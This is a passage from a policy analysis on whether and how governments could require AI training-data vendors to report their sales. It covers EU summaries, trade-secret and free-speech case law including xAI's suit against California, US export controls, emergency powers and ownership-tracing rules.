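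The EU summary goes further in some respects. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it covers every stage of training, including the late stages in which developers use environments. A company that downloads an existing model and trains it further can also become responsible for a summary if its changes are large enough, but it has to describe only the data it added. This could apply to a buyer that used the sample order to turn a free model into an agent.

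Even so, the summary would show very little about the order. Ready-made datasets from a vendor go under private data from third parties, where the developer names them only if they are publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms. Tasks that people wrote to order would probably go under "other sources", which requires only a narrative description. The reported size of the training data would not reveal the purchase either, because the developer gives it in three broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). If each of the 10,000 tasks contained 10,000 tokens, the whole order would come to 100 million tokens, a tenth of that band's lower limit.

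Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for the summaries that developers had published by January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The EU's AI Office was not due to start enforcing the duty until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027, so these results are better evidence of companies' willingness to publish early than of how the law will work in the long run.

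Blankvoort and colleagues then scored the five documents on up to 242 points. Microsoft's document scored 33 percent for transparency. It answered one question about training data by saying that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. The summary from the image company Bria AI scored 100 percent in the section on private data. It described a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little. A developer can therefore complete the template perfectly and still tell the public almost nothing about its suppliers.

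### Could anyone check and use the reports?

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws tend to fail in three ways. One is what they call the specification gap, in which a law doesn't require the information needed to meet its stated goal. For instance, a writer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs a way to search the training data, and a general description of the sources won't help. The paper also lists vendors' names and contracts as things developers could disclose, but it doesn't link either to an existing law.

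The model form has a specification problem of its own because it serves two aims that need different information. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to concentrate on a clear objective. A legislature that wanted only to block barred buyers could drop about half the form, including the fields for skills and task length, and vendors would hand over much less confidential information.

An enforcement gap exists when companies must disclose information but are not made to disclose it accurately. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found from random samples that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

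California's law has similar weaknesses. It gives no agency specific responsibility for enforcement, and the likely penalty under the state's unfair-competition law is at most $2,500 per violation, about 0.02 percent of the price of the sample order. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vendors would take a fine of that size seriously, whereas compliance with a law that copied California's penalty would depend largely on their goodwill.

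Accuracy is harder to enforce than filing. Shen and colleagues explain that investigators can seldom tell from a finished model what data went into it, partly because a model can learn from a document without repeating it. This is less of an obstacle for vendors' reports, since most of the form describes goods that the vendor still has. Without access to the customer's model, an inspector could open the bundle, count the tasks, try a few and compare the price with the invoice.

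Checking the end user and the declared use would require such access. Hausenloy and colleagues mention proof of training data, an emerging method that a regulator could use to verify which datasets a developer had trained a model on. Vendors could also hide distinctive markers in their data and look for signs of them in the model's output. Both techniques were designed mainly for material that a model learns from directly. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the wording of a task may leave a fainter trace. A buyer with something to hide could also refuse to cooperate or never release the model.

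Comparing different companies' reports may work better. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who know that a disclosure is false, including data vendors. With regular vendor reports, finding a false disclosure would depend less on whether someone complained. If a developer posted a summary in California saying that it had bought no datasets, and a vendor had reported selling it 10,000 tasks, an official could find the contradiction without examining the model. This comparison would not be possible if the developer published nothing, but a large purchase with no matching summary might be a reason to question the developer.

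Finally, an impact gap arises when accurate information changes nobody's behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite American home loans, where borrowers receive so many disclosure forms that they struggle to see the risks. Reports to a specialist office avoid that problem, because the readers can learn what an environment is and ask for clarification. But the office would need enough staff to follow up on odd reports and the power to question buyers.

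The food trade also shows how companies can make a disclosure useless without lying. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. Data vendors might similarly mark every order as possible training for a general agent. An authority could discourage this by requiring a reason based on the order itself, such as the range of programs or the length of the tasks, and by sending back forms that give the same reason for every customer.

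## Court rulings: trade secrets and compelled disclosure

A vendor's report would give officials the name of an AI developer and a description of what its next model is meant to learn. Developers keep that information secret, so vendors could object that the government was taking trade secrets from them and their customers. US courts have heard similar complaints from makers of pesticides, medicines and AI models. Their rulings generally favour confidential reports to an agency, but a government that promises secrecy may have to pay if it breaks the promise.

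### What an order gives away

A developer buys tasks before it trains on them, so an order is an early sign of what its next model will do. Suppose a developer buys 200 tasks in corporate law in the spring and 5,000 in the summer. A rival that saw both orders would know months before the model came out that the developer was moving into legal work, and could order its own tasks in time to compete. If the report also gave the share of tasks that the current model solves, the rival would know where that model was weak.

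A government file of every vendor's orders would reveal the plans of the whole industry, including those of developers that split their purchases so that no vendor sees everything. A rule meant to keep American training data from Chinese developers would therefore create a guide to that data, which foreign intelligence services would want. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and its partners published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports that banks had filed with the US Treasury. A Treasury official went to prison for passing such reports to a reporter, but neither a prison sentence nor a court order can make leaked information secret again.

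Vendors also have to consider how customers would react to a reporting duty, because a vendor could no longer promise a developer that no outsider would see its orders. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach in March.

The AI developer xAI has made a similar argument against AB 2013, California's law requiring public summaries of training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". xAI later added that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

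The objection is stronger for some orders than for others. A rival that saw the report on the sample order would learn that a developer wants an agent for office work, as most leading developers do. It would learn much more from a report on an order for 3,000 tasks in protein chemistry. Neither report would contain the tasks or marking schemes, so the rival would still have to make or buy its own. If every American vendor had the same duty, a developer could not gain secrecy by switching to another American vendor, though it could still try a foreign one.

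### When a trade secret is property

In US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. OpenAI is publicly known to be a Mercor customer, so that fact can't be a trade secret. The number of tasks it orders in each occupation might well be one if both companies limit who can see the figures. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a claim is easier to make for specific information, such as a recipe, than for a general description, because a competitor can copy a recipe. On the model form, the success rate of an unreleased model would have the best claim to protection, and the description "spreadsheets, email and scheduling" would have a fairly weak one.

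A trade secret can also be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company can argue that the government has in effect seized the secret, but Hattingh knew of no company that had won a trade-secret case that way. Companies have done better by arguing that a regulation damages their property so badly that they deserve compensation. Courts then consider whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, how much money the owner loses, and what kind of action the government has taken.

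### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them. Its applications to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) included formulas and the results of health, safety and environmental studies. Congress twice changed the rules on disclosing this data, and Monsanto argued that disclosure would take its property.

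The answer depended on what protections the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. The summary below follows the account in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a later ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
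| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing specific about secrecy | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA would not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data, secret or not | No |

Monsanto had an explicit assurance of confidentiality only between the 1972 and 1978 amendments, and publishing the studies it submitted in that period would break that assurance. Before 1972, it had no such promise and worked in an industry that the government had long regulated. A general federal law against officials leaking trade secrets did not guarantee confidentiality. After 1978, the company knew that the EPA might publish its studies and submitted them anyway in exchange for the right to sell its products. The Court would not block disclosure even of the studies submitted between the amendments. The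 government may take property if it pays, so Monsanto had to seek compensation afterwards.

The case concerned what the EPA did with the data, and giving the data to the agency was not itself the taking. Information that officials keep confidential remains a trade secret, and its owner can still profit from it. This is the best legal reply to the trade-secret objection. A vendor that reported the sample order in confidence would struggle to show that it had lost any property.

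Under *Monsanto*, the government might owe compensation if a reporting law promised complete secrecy and officials later published a report. Lawmakers could instead write exceptions into the law, such as sharing reports with Congress, other agencies or allied governments. Vendors that reported under those terms would have little basis to object when officials used the exceptions, but each exception would make developers trust the system less.

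A data vendor could argue that its position differs from Monsanto's after 1978. Monsanto got a pesticide registration in return for its data, whereas a vendor needs no permission to sell tasks. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court refused to treat the chance to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit like that registration. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state ingredient lists it could publish.

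The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that Oregon would commit a taking every time it published a drug company's trade secret under its price-reporting law, partly because companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect disclosure rules. The law requires drug companies to report costs, profits and the reasons for a price increase when a drug costing at least $100 a month goes up by 10 percent or more in a year. Oregon publishes most of this information, but it can publish a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets and Oregon had published none of them, though its lawyer admitted that the lawsuit might have been part of the reason.

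Because data vendors have seen very little regulation, they could claim stronger expectations of secrecy. But they would face the same reply Hattingh gave xAI, that a young industry has no long tradition of legal protection to rely on and should expect regulation. Neither argument matters much unless the government publishes the reports. The Supreme Court may review the Ninth Circuit's ruling, because the drug companies' trade association has asked it to take the case. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear it, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

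### xAI's suit against California

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no secrets. In January it asked a federal judge to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI faced a real enough threat of enforcement to bring the case and that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its method of cleaning data was distinctive, so its property claim was too vague to justify stopping the law. A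 developer objecting to a vendor's report could avoid this mistake by identifying a particular data order and explaining how a rival could use that information.

xAI's free-speech claim came closer. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between products. The state therefore had to show only that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but it needed to show that it was likely to. He also rejected, for the time being, the complaint that terms such as "dataset" were too vague. xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint.

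xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28, that Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and that the disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so the constitutional claims will probably still be undecided after the court rules.

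Some of California's supporters argue that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business, according to S.T.O.P. (2026). But xAI wrote its summary to give nothing away, so the lack of harm is weak evidence about whether a fuller summary would be harmful.

### From public summaries to confidential reports

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, and a trade secret posted on a public website is no longer secret. A confidential report keeps the information secret, so the choice between a public summary and a confidential report matters a great deal for property claims. Hattingh, who is generally sceptical of xAI's case, concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest with less harm to the company.

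Free-speech law gives confidential reports an advantage, but a more qualified one. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished reports to an agency from messages that a company must give the public, and described earlier rulings that upheld reporting requirements. One of them concerned a tax form on which the filer must name each person who makes a large cash payment and anyone on whose behalf it is made, much like the customer and beneficial-owner lines of the model form. An appeals court held in 1995 that the tax form did not compel speech in the constitutional sense, because it only required the filer to pass on information that clients had given him.

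However, a reporting law can face strict scrutiny even if the reports are confidential. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied that standard to a California law that required online companies to report confidentially on how their services might expose children to harmful material. Those companies had to give opinions on a sensitive subject. In a data vendor's report, the price and number of tasks are facts, but the vendor's view of whether its customer's stated purpose is believable is closer to opinion. Oregon's law was in between, since it required companies to explain why they had raised prices. Two of the three judges allowed that requirement. The third would have struck it down, though he accepted the requirements to report prices and revenue.

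xAI argues that the Oregon case should not count against it because Oregon's companies reported to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, replied that Oregon publishes the reports it receives. If xAI won on this point, the ruling could actually help a confidential reporting law for data vendors.

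The government would still need a good reason for collecting the reports. Confidential reports can't help consumers compare products, so it would have to justify them on grounds of national security or safety. It should also expect judges to ask whether it uses what it collects. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state confidential lists of their major donors. The state collected these lists from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them in investigations, and it had accidentally published nearly 2,000 of them on its website. That case was about freedom of association, which a company buying spreadsheet tasks could hardly invoke, but it suggests that the government should collect only the reports it expects to use.

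### Safeguards and what they cost

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already requires the Commerce Department to withhold what companies submit under its licensing and reporting rules, unless the secretary of commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can also ask for the information. Confidentiality barely hinders officials because they still see the full report. But the act is mainly about exports, so it would suit reports on foreign buyers better than reports on an American start-up that might be developing agents in secret.

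Reports on domestic sales would need their own confidentiality clause or would depend on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies if the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Before releasing such information, an agency usually consults the company that submitted it. For training data that would be the vendor, but the secret may belong to the developer, so a law should require notice to the developer as well.

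The public would still have to rely on leaks to learn about sales to Chinese developers. Publishing yearly totals would help a little, but the market is so small that the totals could be used to identify buyers. If only one developer bought virology tasks, for example, the virology total would equal that developer's order.

Replacing customers' names with numbers could make a stolen file less useful. Each customer would have the same number with every vendor, and a separate office would keep the list of names. Officials could still add up a customer's purchases across vendors, though people in the trade might guess the largest customers from the amounts.

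Officials would lose more useful information if product codes were vague. A code for "office software" would hide the 500 programs in the sample order, which are the best reason to doubt the customer's stated purpose. Reporting task counts in bands would also make split orders harder to detect. If a buyer placed one order with each of three vendors, and each order fell in a band of 1,000 to 5,000 tasks, the total could be anywhere from 3,000 to 15,000. An authority with a limit of 5,000 could not tell whether the buyer had exceeded it.

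Delaying reports protects developers' plans because the details of an order lose much of their commercial value once the model is on sale. Large investment managers, whose holdings can reveal their strategies, have 45 days after the end of each quarter to report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A six-month delay for data vendors would protect developers better but be much worse for officials. The sample order arrives in batches over six months, so a report six months after the last batch would come about a year after the first, when the buyer might have finished training. A delay would also defeat a rule against barred buyers, unless it applied only to the description of the tasks. The vendor could report the customer's owner before delivery and the skills the tasks cover later.

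If vendors kept the records and produced them on request, as companies do under the Justice Department's rule on personal data, officials would struggle to find split orders. Requests could also alert the buyer to an investigation. The law would have to let vendors challenge a request, because in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest registers to the police on demand without a chance to get a neutral review first. Records are not necessarily safer with vendors either, as Mercor's breach showed.

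A reasonable compromise would be to require vendors to file only a short notice of the price and the buyer's ultimate parent for most large sales, and to describe the tasks only if officials ask. Sales involving sensitive subjects such as network intrusion would still require a full report at once. Officials would be slower to notice someone building a general agent from ordinary office tasks, since at first they would see only the spending. But a thief who copied the government's file would learn who was spending heavily and little about what most of those buyers were training.

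### Confidentiality agreements

Contracts commonly forbid vendors to name their customers or reveal what those customers ordered. These contracts usually make an exception for disclosures required by law, and a vendor whose contract lacked one would still not have to break the law to honor it. A reporting duty would therefore override the agreement, at least in an American court. A foreign customer might still sue under its own country's law.

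A vendor that reports a suspicion voluntarily has less protection, because the exception may cover only what the law requires. US banking law protects banks from customer lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, and data vendors would need similar protection. The law also forbids banks from telling a customer that they have filed such a report, whereas many confidentiality agreements require the vendor to warn its customer before any compelled disclosure. That requirement is reasonable for routine reports, but a law would have to override it for suspicious orders.

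Contractors sign confidentiality agreements too. Since 2016, federal law has protected individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A contractor could use this protection to report a barred buyer, but could not count on it when merely uneasy about a lawful sale.

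## Statutes: which vendors and buyers a duty could reach

A government can demand reports only where its law reaches the vendor, the buyer or the goods. US officials can already require reports on most sales that American vendors make abroad. Their power over purely domestic sales is doubtful, and they can do little about a sale between two foreign companies.

### An American vendor and an American buyer

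If the buyer in the sample order were a Californian start-up with American owners, the statutes behind the cloud and chip rules would be of little use, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers only dealings with foreigners and the Export Control Reform Act mainly covers exports.

The most likely existing legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department has long used to send compulsory surveys to industries that matter for defence. Biden used it in an October 2023 order to make AI developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order. Officials could use a survey to ask the biggest data vendors who their customers are and what each has bought. A permanent duty to report every large sale would be easier to challenge as something Congress never intended, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. A reporting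 duty meant to find undeclared development of agents therefore needs a new statute. A state could also pass one for vendors within its borders, such as Mercor, which is based in San Francisco.

The position changes a little if a Chinese developer owns the Californian buyer. The export happens when the buyer sends the files on to Beijing, not when the vendor delivers them within California. The vendor could still break export law by making the sale if it knew the buyer would send them without a required licence. A vendor that didn't know this would have nothing to report.

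### How export law treats environments and tasks

When the buyer is abroad, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) may apply. Under BIS's rules on scope, they cover items in the United States and American-origin items anywhere in the world. Items that are not on the Commerce Department's control list are still regulated, in a residual class called EAR99. Exporters can usually send these without a licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

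The sample order is partly software and partly text. BIS defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, so the 500 copies of office programs qualify, along with any grader written as code. The regulations cover text only if it counts as "technology", meaning information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. Instructions for etching a chip count, but a request to compare two office leases and the lawyer's marking scheme for it probably don't.

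Government lawyers could argue that an AI model is software, and that tasks for training it are information for its development. A vendor would reply that no single task is necessary, since the developer could leave out any one and still finish the model. The vendor can't easily get a firm answer in advance, because BIS warns companies not to treat its classifications and advisory opinions as rulings on whether the regulations apply.

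Published material is also exempt. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, software or technology is published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. A dataset that anyone may buy but nobody may resell would not qualify. A vendor could avoid export law by letting buyers share its environments freely, but it would lose the four- or fivefold premium that some customers pay for exclusivity.

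These definitions already matter for one important buyer, the Zhipu group, several of whose companies have been on the Entity List since January 2025. An exporter needs a licence to send those companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. An American vendor would therefore probably need a licence to send Zhipu a simulated office today, however harmless the software, but might not need one for the written tasks alone. The reported sales of environments to Z.ai are unconfirmed, and a sale before the listing, or of text only, could have been lawful.

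Officials could extend this to other Chinese developers without a new statute. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. BIS could also control the goods themselves. It has a temporary category for items whose permanent classification is undecided, and in 2020 it used that category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. An entry for reinforcement-learning environments could let vendors sell to most foreign buyers on condition that they report each sale. Vendors now generally file nothing when they deliver an unrestricted environment by download, because the export declarations required for physical goods do not cover software sent electronically.

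Hosting the environment on the vendor's own servers would weaken this basis, because the files would never leave those servers and the November rule on remote access covers only chips. The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A similar clause would help data vendors that already wanted to report a customer, but a vendor could still stay silent to keep the customer.

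### An expert's labour

Some customers hire Mercor's experts by the hour. If an American banker spends a week correcting a model's spreadsheets for a Chinese developer, the banker may not send any software or technology abroad. Export law mostly controls items and covers services only for certain uses.

BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) lists the activities of Americans that the 2018 statute covers, which concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, factories for chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence. The resulting regulation, eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, forbids Americans to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist most of these uses, unless they have a licence. These controls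 would cover a biologist who knowingly wrote tasks for a germ-weapons project, or a linguist working for Chinese military intelligence. They would not cover the banker, because building a commercial AI model is not on the list.

Congress widened the statute in 2022 to cover work for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed rules to implement the change, but they were not final in August 2026. That month, senators and representatives complained to the commerce secretary that foreign intelligence agencies could still legally hire American consultants and buy American AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). Even once final, the rules would cover work for a company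 like Alibaba only if officials could connect that work to a foreign military, security or intelligence service.

BIS has stretched its power over services before. The same regulation requires Americans to get a licence to service equipment in certain Chinese chip factories, because BIS reasons that the work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS could try to make the same argument about training advanced AI agents. The argument would be reasonable for virology tasks but strained for spreadsheet tasks, and it would create a duty to get a licence rather than a duty to report. A dependable duty to report experts' work for foreign AI developers would need new legislation or IEEPA, which can cover services.

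### Dagher's argument and the limit on emergency powers

Dagher argues that policymakers can stop sales to Chinese developers under an existing law, IEEPA. The Justice Department's current data rule, issued under that act, is not enough because, as Dagher points out, it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. His plan therefore needs a new executive order declaring the supply of AI development services to countries such as China an emergency, followed by a new Justice Department rule. Existing law lets the president start this process but does not yet forbid most of the sales.

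The new rule would restrict or prohibit "covered AI development services", including experts' worked reasoning and reinforcement-learning environments. It would list the services and developers it covered, and officials could update both lists. IEEPA lets the president demand records and sworn reports about transactions it covers, so the same order could support a reporting duty instead of a ban. Adding developers to the Entity List would be quicker, but it would not cover experts' labour and might not cover the written tasks.

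Dagher counts on whistleblower rewards from a statute that pays 10 to 30 percent, from a $300 million pool, for reporting violations of IEEPA. If the percentage applies to the penalty, an informant whose report led to a $5 million fine could receive $500,000 to $1.5 million, which is a strong incentive for a contractor who knows who the buyer is.

The main legal obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. It prevents the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", trade in "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. A set of 10,000 written problems with model answers could also qualify, since it resembles a textbook.

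Dagher would avoid the amendment by regulating, as a service, data made to a customer's specification and leaving public datasets and open-source environments alone. The distinction has some support, because the Treasury has long read the exemption to cover only material that already exists in full when the parties make their deal. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court deferred to that reading of an unclear statute and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had dealt with Iranian companies over planning software. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. Two federal judges also read the amendment broadly in 2020, when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

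Even if judges accept Dagher's distinction, it leaves a large gap. The sample order is custom work and would be covered. A vendor would have a much better claim to the exemption for a dataset that it finished last year and sells to several customers, and Chinese developers reportedly buy such ready-made data. A vendor could also listen to what developers ask for at conferences, build a package on its own initiative, and sell it once it was complete.

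A reporting duty burdens a seller much less than a ban, but a vendor would still have grounds to object because the Berman Amendment uses the words "regulate" and "indirectly." Export law is a safer basis for ready-made software because the Berman Amendment limits only emergency powers. Congress could also avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a separate statute, although the First Amendment would still apply.

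### Tracing owners under the Affiliates Rule

A listed developer can easily avoid restrictions if it can buy through a subsidiary. Until September 2025, BIS treated subsidiaries as legally distinct and did not automatically extend a parent company's restrictions to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) describes the new rule, which extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List or a related list to any foreign company in which listed owners hold at least a 50 percent stake, directly or indirectly.

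Like the Justice Department, BIS adds the owners' stakes together, so the rule applies if one listed company owns 45 percent of a buyer and another owns 5 percent. The buyer is then subject to the stricter of the two owners' restrictions, even if those come from the owner with 5 percent.

Suppose the customer in the sample order is a Singapore company, wholly owned by a holding company that Zhipu wholly owns. With the rule in force, the vendor would need a licence to send the simulated offices. It would be liable for sending them without one even if it did not know Zhipu was involved, though its ignorance could reduce the penalty.

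The rule explicitly requires a seller to investigate only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a foreign customer has a listed owner. The seller must then determine the size of the stake or, if it can't, get a licence or find an exception before going ahead. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) describes a broader duty to trace beneficial owners, not merely check names against lists. A seller that never looks can still face a penalty, so a cautious vendor would follow the broader version.

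Like the Justice Department's test, the rule does not cover a buyer incorporated in Delaware or one in which a listed owner holds 49 percent, although BIS treats both a stake that large and a director who sits on both boards as warning signs. It also does not cover the subsidiaries of an unlisted developer. As a model for data vendors, the rule is better for making them investigate foreign buyers than for identifying all their customers.

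Tracing owners is also slow and expensive, though less so for data vendors, which have few customers. Parker Poe reports that no commercial screening tool can add up ownership stakes across the different lists, and that BIS has its longest licensing backlog in over 30 years. BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, which is unlikely to include the time needed to trace a chain of holding companies.

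There is little evidence of how well the rule works, because it was in force for only six weeks. The government suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of trade negotiations with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The government could suspend an agency rule that imposed an ownership duty on data vendors in the same way, though it would be harder to suspend a duty that Congress wrote into a statute.

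### Mercor's Asian office

Mercor plans to open its Asian office in 2027, according to two people who spoke to Osawa. If the office opened in Singapore and sold to a Chinese developer, for example, US jurisdiction over the sale would depend on the office's legal form, its staff and where the goods came from.

If the office is a branch, it is legally part of Mercor. For its controls on Americans' activities, BIS uses a definition of "U.S. person" that includes foreign branches of American companies but does not mention foreign subsidiaries. The definition also includes American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they work, and anyone in the United States. A separately incorporated Singapore subsidiary would therefore fall outside the definition, although it would still cover an American manager who worked there.

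The origin of the goods is a separate test, as these examples show.

| Sale from Singapore | Does the EAR cover the software? | Who is a US person? |
|---|---|---|
| A branch sells an environment built in San Francisco | Yes | The branch and any American staff |
| A subsidiary sells the same environment | Yes, because it is of American origin | Only the American staff |
| A subsidiary sells an environment that Singaporeans built there | Usually not | Only the American staff |
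| A subsidiary adds American software to an environment built in Singapore | Only if it adds enough software of a controlled kind | Only the American staff |
| A subsidiary stores its Singapore-built environment on a server in California | Yes, while it is there | Only the American staff and anyone working in the United States |

Being a US person currently makes little difference to an ordinary sale of office tasks, because the controls on Americans' services concern weapons, military intelligence and chipmaking. It would matter a great deal if Congress used the same definition for a reporting duty. Mercor could then avoid reporting Chinese orders by taking them through a foreign subsidiary and having local experts write the tasks.

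Lawmakers could prevent this by making the American parent report for every company it controls. The regulations already contain a suitable test, written for encryption products. A foreign company counts as a US subsidiary if an American company holds at least 25 percent of its votes and nobody else holds as much. It also counts if the American company can appoint its chief operating officer or most of its board. With that test, the office's legal form would not affect the duty to report.

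A vendor could respond by moving its parent company abroad. The American business would still have to report its own sales, but not those of a sister company in Singapore. The duty might still cover some of the sister company's sales if managers in San Francisco directed them. The Justice Department's data rule, for instance, forbids Americans to knowingly direct a foreign company's sale that would be illegal if an American made it.

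### Conflicts with foreign law

A vendor with an office abroad must also obey local law. Parker Poe warns that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may bar companies from obtaining the ownership details that BIS wants.

The conflict with the GDPR is manageable because the regulation protects information about people rather than companies. A vendor can ask a French buyer for the name of its corporate parent without much risk. To collect individual shareholders' names and addresses, the vendor needs a lawful ground, and an American legal duty is not enough because only duties under EU or member-state law qualify. The vendor would probably have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the shareholders' privacy. Checking their names has also become harder since 2022, when the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened registers of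 beneficial owners to the general public. A reporting form that asks for individuals only when the buyer has no corporate parent would avoid much of this difficulty.

China's law conflicts more directly. It forbids organisations from carrying out or helping with discriminatory measures that foreign governments take against Chinese companies, and it lets the injured company sue. If Mercor's office were in Shanghai and refused an order from Zhipu because of the Entity List, the refusal might break Chinese law, and passing on Zhipu's ownership details could cause trouble too. An office in Singapore, with no staff or property in China, would run a smaller risk.

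A duty to report every large buyer, including American ones, would be harder to call discriminatory than one that singled out Chinese companies. It would not remove the conflict, because another Chinese law restricts giving foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored in China without permission. A US statute should therefore specify what happens when a customer can't lawfully answer. If the vendor could write "withheld under local law" and deliver the goods, barred buyers would soon use that answer to get around the rule. When a buyer has a known listed owner, the Affiliates Rule requires the seller to hold the sale until it determines the size of the owner's stake or gets a licence. The same requirement would suit a data rule aimed at such buyers.

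### A foreign vendor and a foreign buyer

When Appen, the Australian vendor, sells tasks written outside the United States to a developer in Beijing, American law has little basis for regulating the sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export regulations cover foreign goods that contain controlled American parts and some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. This gives BIS considerable power over foreign chips, because factories use American equipment to make them, but a lawyer in Sydney can write a task without using any such equipment.

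Dagher notes that vendors increasingly use leading AI models to generate data and judge other models' attempts. Many of those models are American, and BIS could try to treat tasks written with them as a direct product. It would first have to specify which models counted, soon after deleting its export category for model weights. It would then have to exclude the many ordinary documents that foreign companies write with American chatbots.

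Putting pressure on vendors through their American customers would be more practical. Congress could forbid large American developers to buy from any vendor that does not report all its sales, including those to foreign buyers. This would give a strong reason to comply to foreign vendors that depend on OpenAI or Google, but not to China's growing domestic vendors, which have few American customers to lose.

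For the remaining sales, the United States would need other governments to pass their own rules. If an Australian vendor used programmers in India to fill the sample order for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, Australia could require the vendor to report the sale, and Singapore could establish who owns the buyer. India could require the firm that recruits the programmers to name its foreign client. The three governments would have to exchange records to see the whole order, preferably with the same customer number on each record.

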